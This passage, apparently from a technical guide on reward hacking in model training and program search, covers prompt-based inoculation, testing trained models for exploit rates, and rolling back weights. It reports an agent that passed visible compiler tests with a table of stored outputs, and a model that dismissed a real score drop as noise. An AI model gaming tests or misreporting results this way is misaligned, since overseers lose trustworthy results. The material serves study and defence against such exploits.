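The first prompt keeps exploits rare, so the search can still produce useful programs. If an exploit gets through, the second prompt makes it less surprising, so the model learns less from it, as in inoculation. Because the second prompt permits exploits, training on honest answers that follow it should teach the model to stay honest even when exploits are allowed. Wichers and colleagues suggest a similar method for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers under an ordinary prompt and is trained on them under an inoculation prompt.

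The perfect-labels experiment did the reverse, generating answers with a prompt that encouraged exploits and training the model on them with a more innocent prompt. This raised the exploit rate, which supports the idea that the difference between the two prompts matters but does not show how well recontextualisation prevents exploits. Recontextualisation also trains the model on answers that may be unlikely under the training prompt, which can make reinforcement learning less stable.

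Forbidding exploits in both prompts is less effective. In Hu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, it delayed and reduced exploits but did not prevent them. When an exploit earns a reward despite a prohibition, training may teach the model to ignore the prohibition. Any of these methods can include a KL anchor, but it caps the growth of exploits only if the scores are bounded.

### Testing the trained model

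After training, an operator can compare how often the trained proposer and the original produce exploits on new tasks, starting from an empty archive. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a third model, trained in the same environment without the exploitable flaw. If that model also produces more exploits than the original, the cause is probably training in general rather than the exploit.

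In *Steering RL Training*, the test problems used ten different names for the test function, so a model that had only memorized the original name would fail. But the flaw was always the same, so the high exploit rate is weak evidence about whether the model would look for other flaws.

The test needs a large sample, since 300 answers without an exploit are compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. The test searches also need to be long enough. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and held-out pass rates at each step of a search. The gaps for Codex and Claude Code started fairly small and clearly increased at later steps. The worst tenth of runs often got worse as the search continued. But the typical gap stayed fairly flat with a strategy that refined one program and kept the best version so far. None of these experiments trained a model, so the increases came from the search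 alone.

In one search for a C compiler, the agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later wrote a table of stored outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected the table. Checking only the first program for exploits would have missed this.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but not together, so the gap doesn't directly measure the exploit rate. It tended to be larger on bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though with a lot of scatter. A fair test should therefore include long searches and large tasks, give both models the same budget, and have someone inspect the winning programs.

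### Rolling back

Deleting an exploit and everything derived from it is enough after a frozen run, but after a training run the operator also has to restore earlier weights. With an adapter, this means unloading it or returning to a saved version. In *Steering RL Training*, exploits took over after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps, so saving a copy every 20 steps would have preserved some of the earlier learning. But a late copy may already produce exploits more often, so it needs the same test as the final model. Before resuming, the operator must also repair the evaluator and remove both the exploits and the discarded model's answers from the training data.

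Rolling back usually sacrifices useful skills and perhaps a record score, so it is tempting to explain away a bad test result. Huang and colleagues describe a comparable mistake with harnesses. The score of one model's harness fell from 49.7 to 45.4 points, and the model attributed most of the drop to noise, although scores for identical harnesses had differed by at most 2.2 points. It submitted the worse version without retesting the better one. Of the three models whose runs the researchers examined in detail, only one restored its best harness. An operator can reduce this risk by deciding before training how large a rise in the exploit rate will trigger a rollback and how many samples the test will use.
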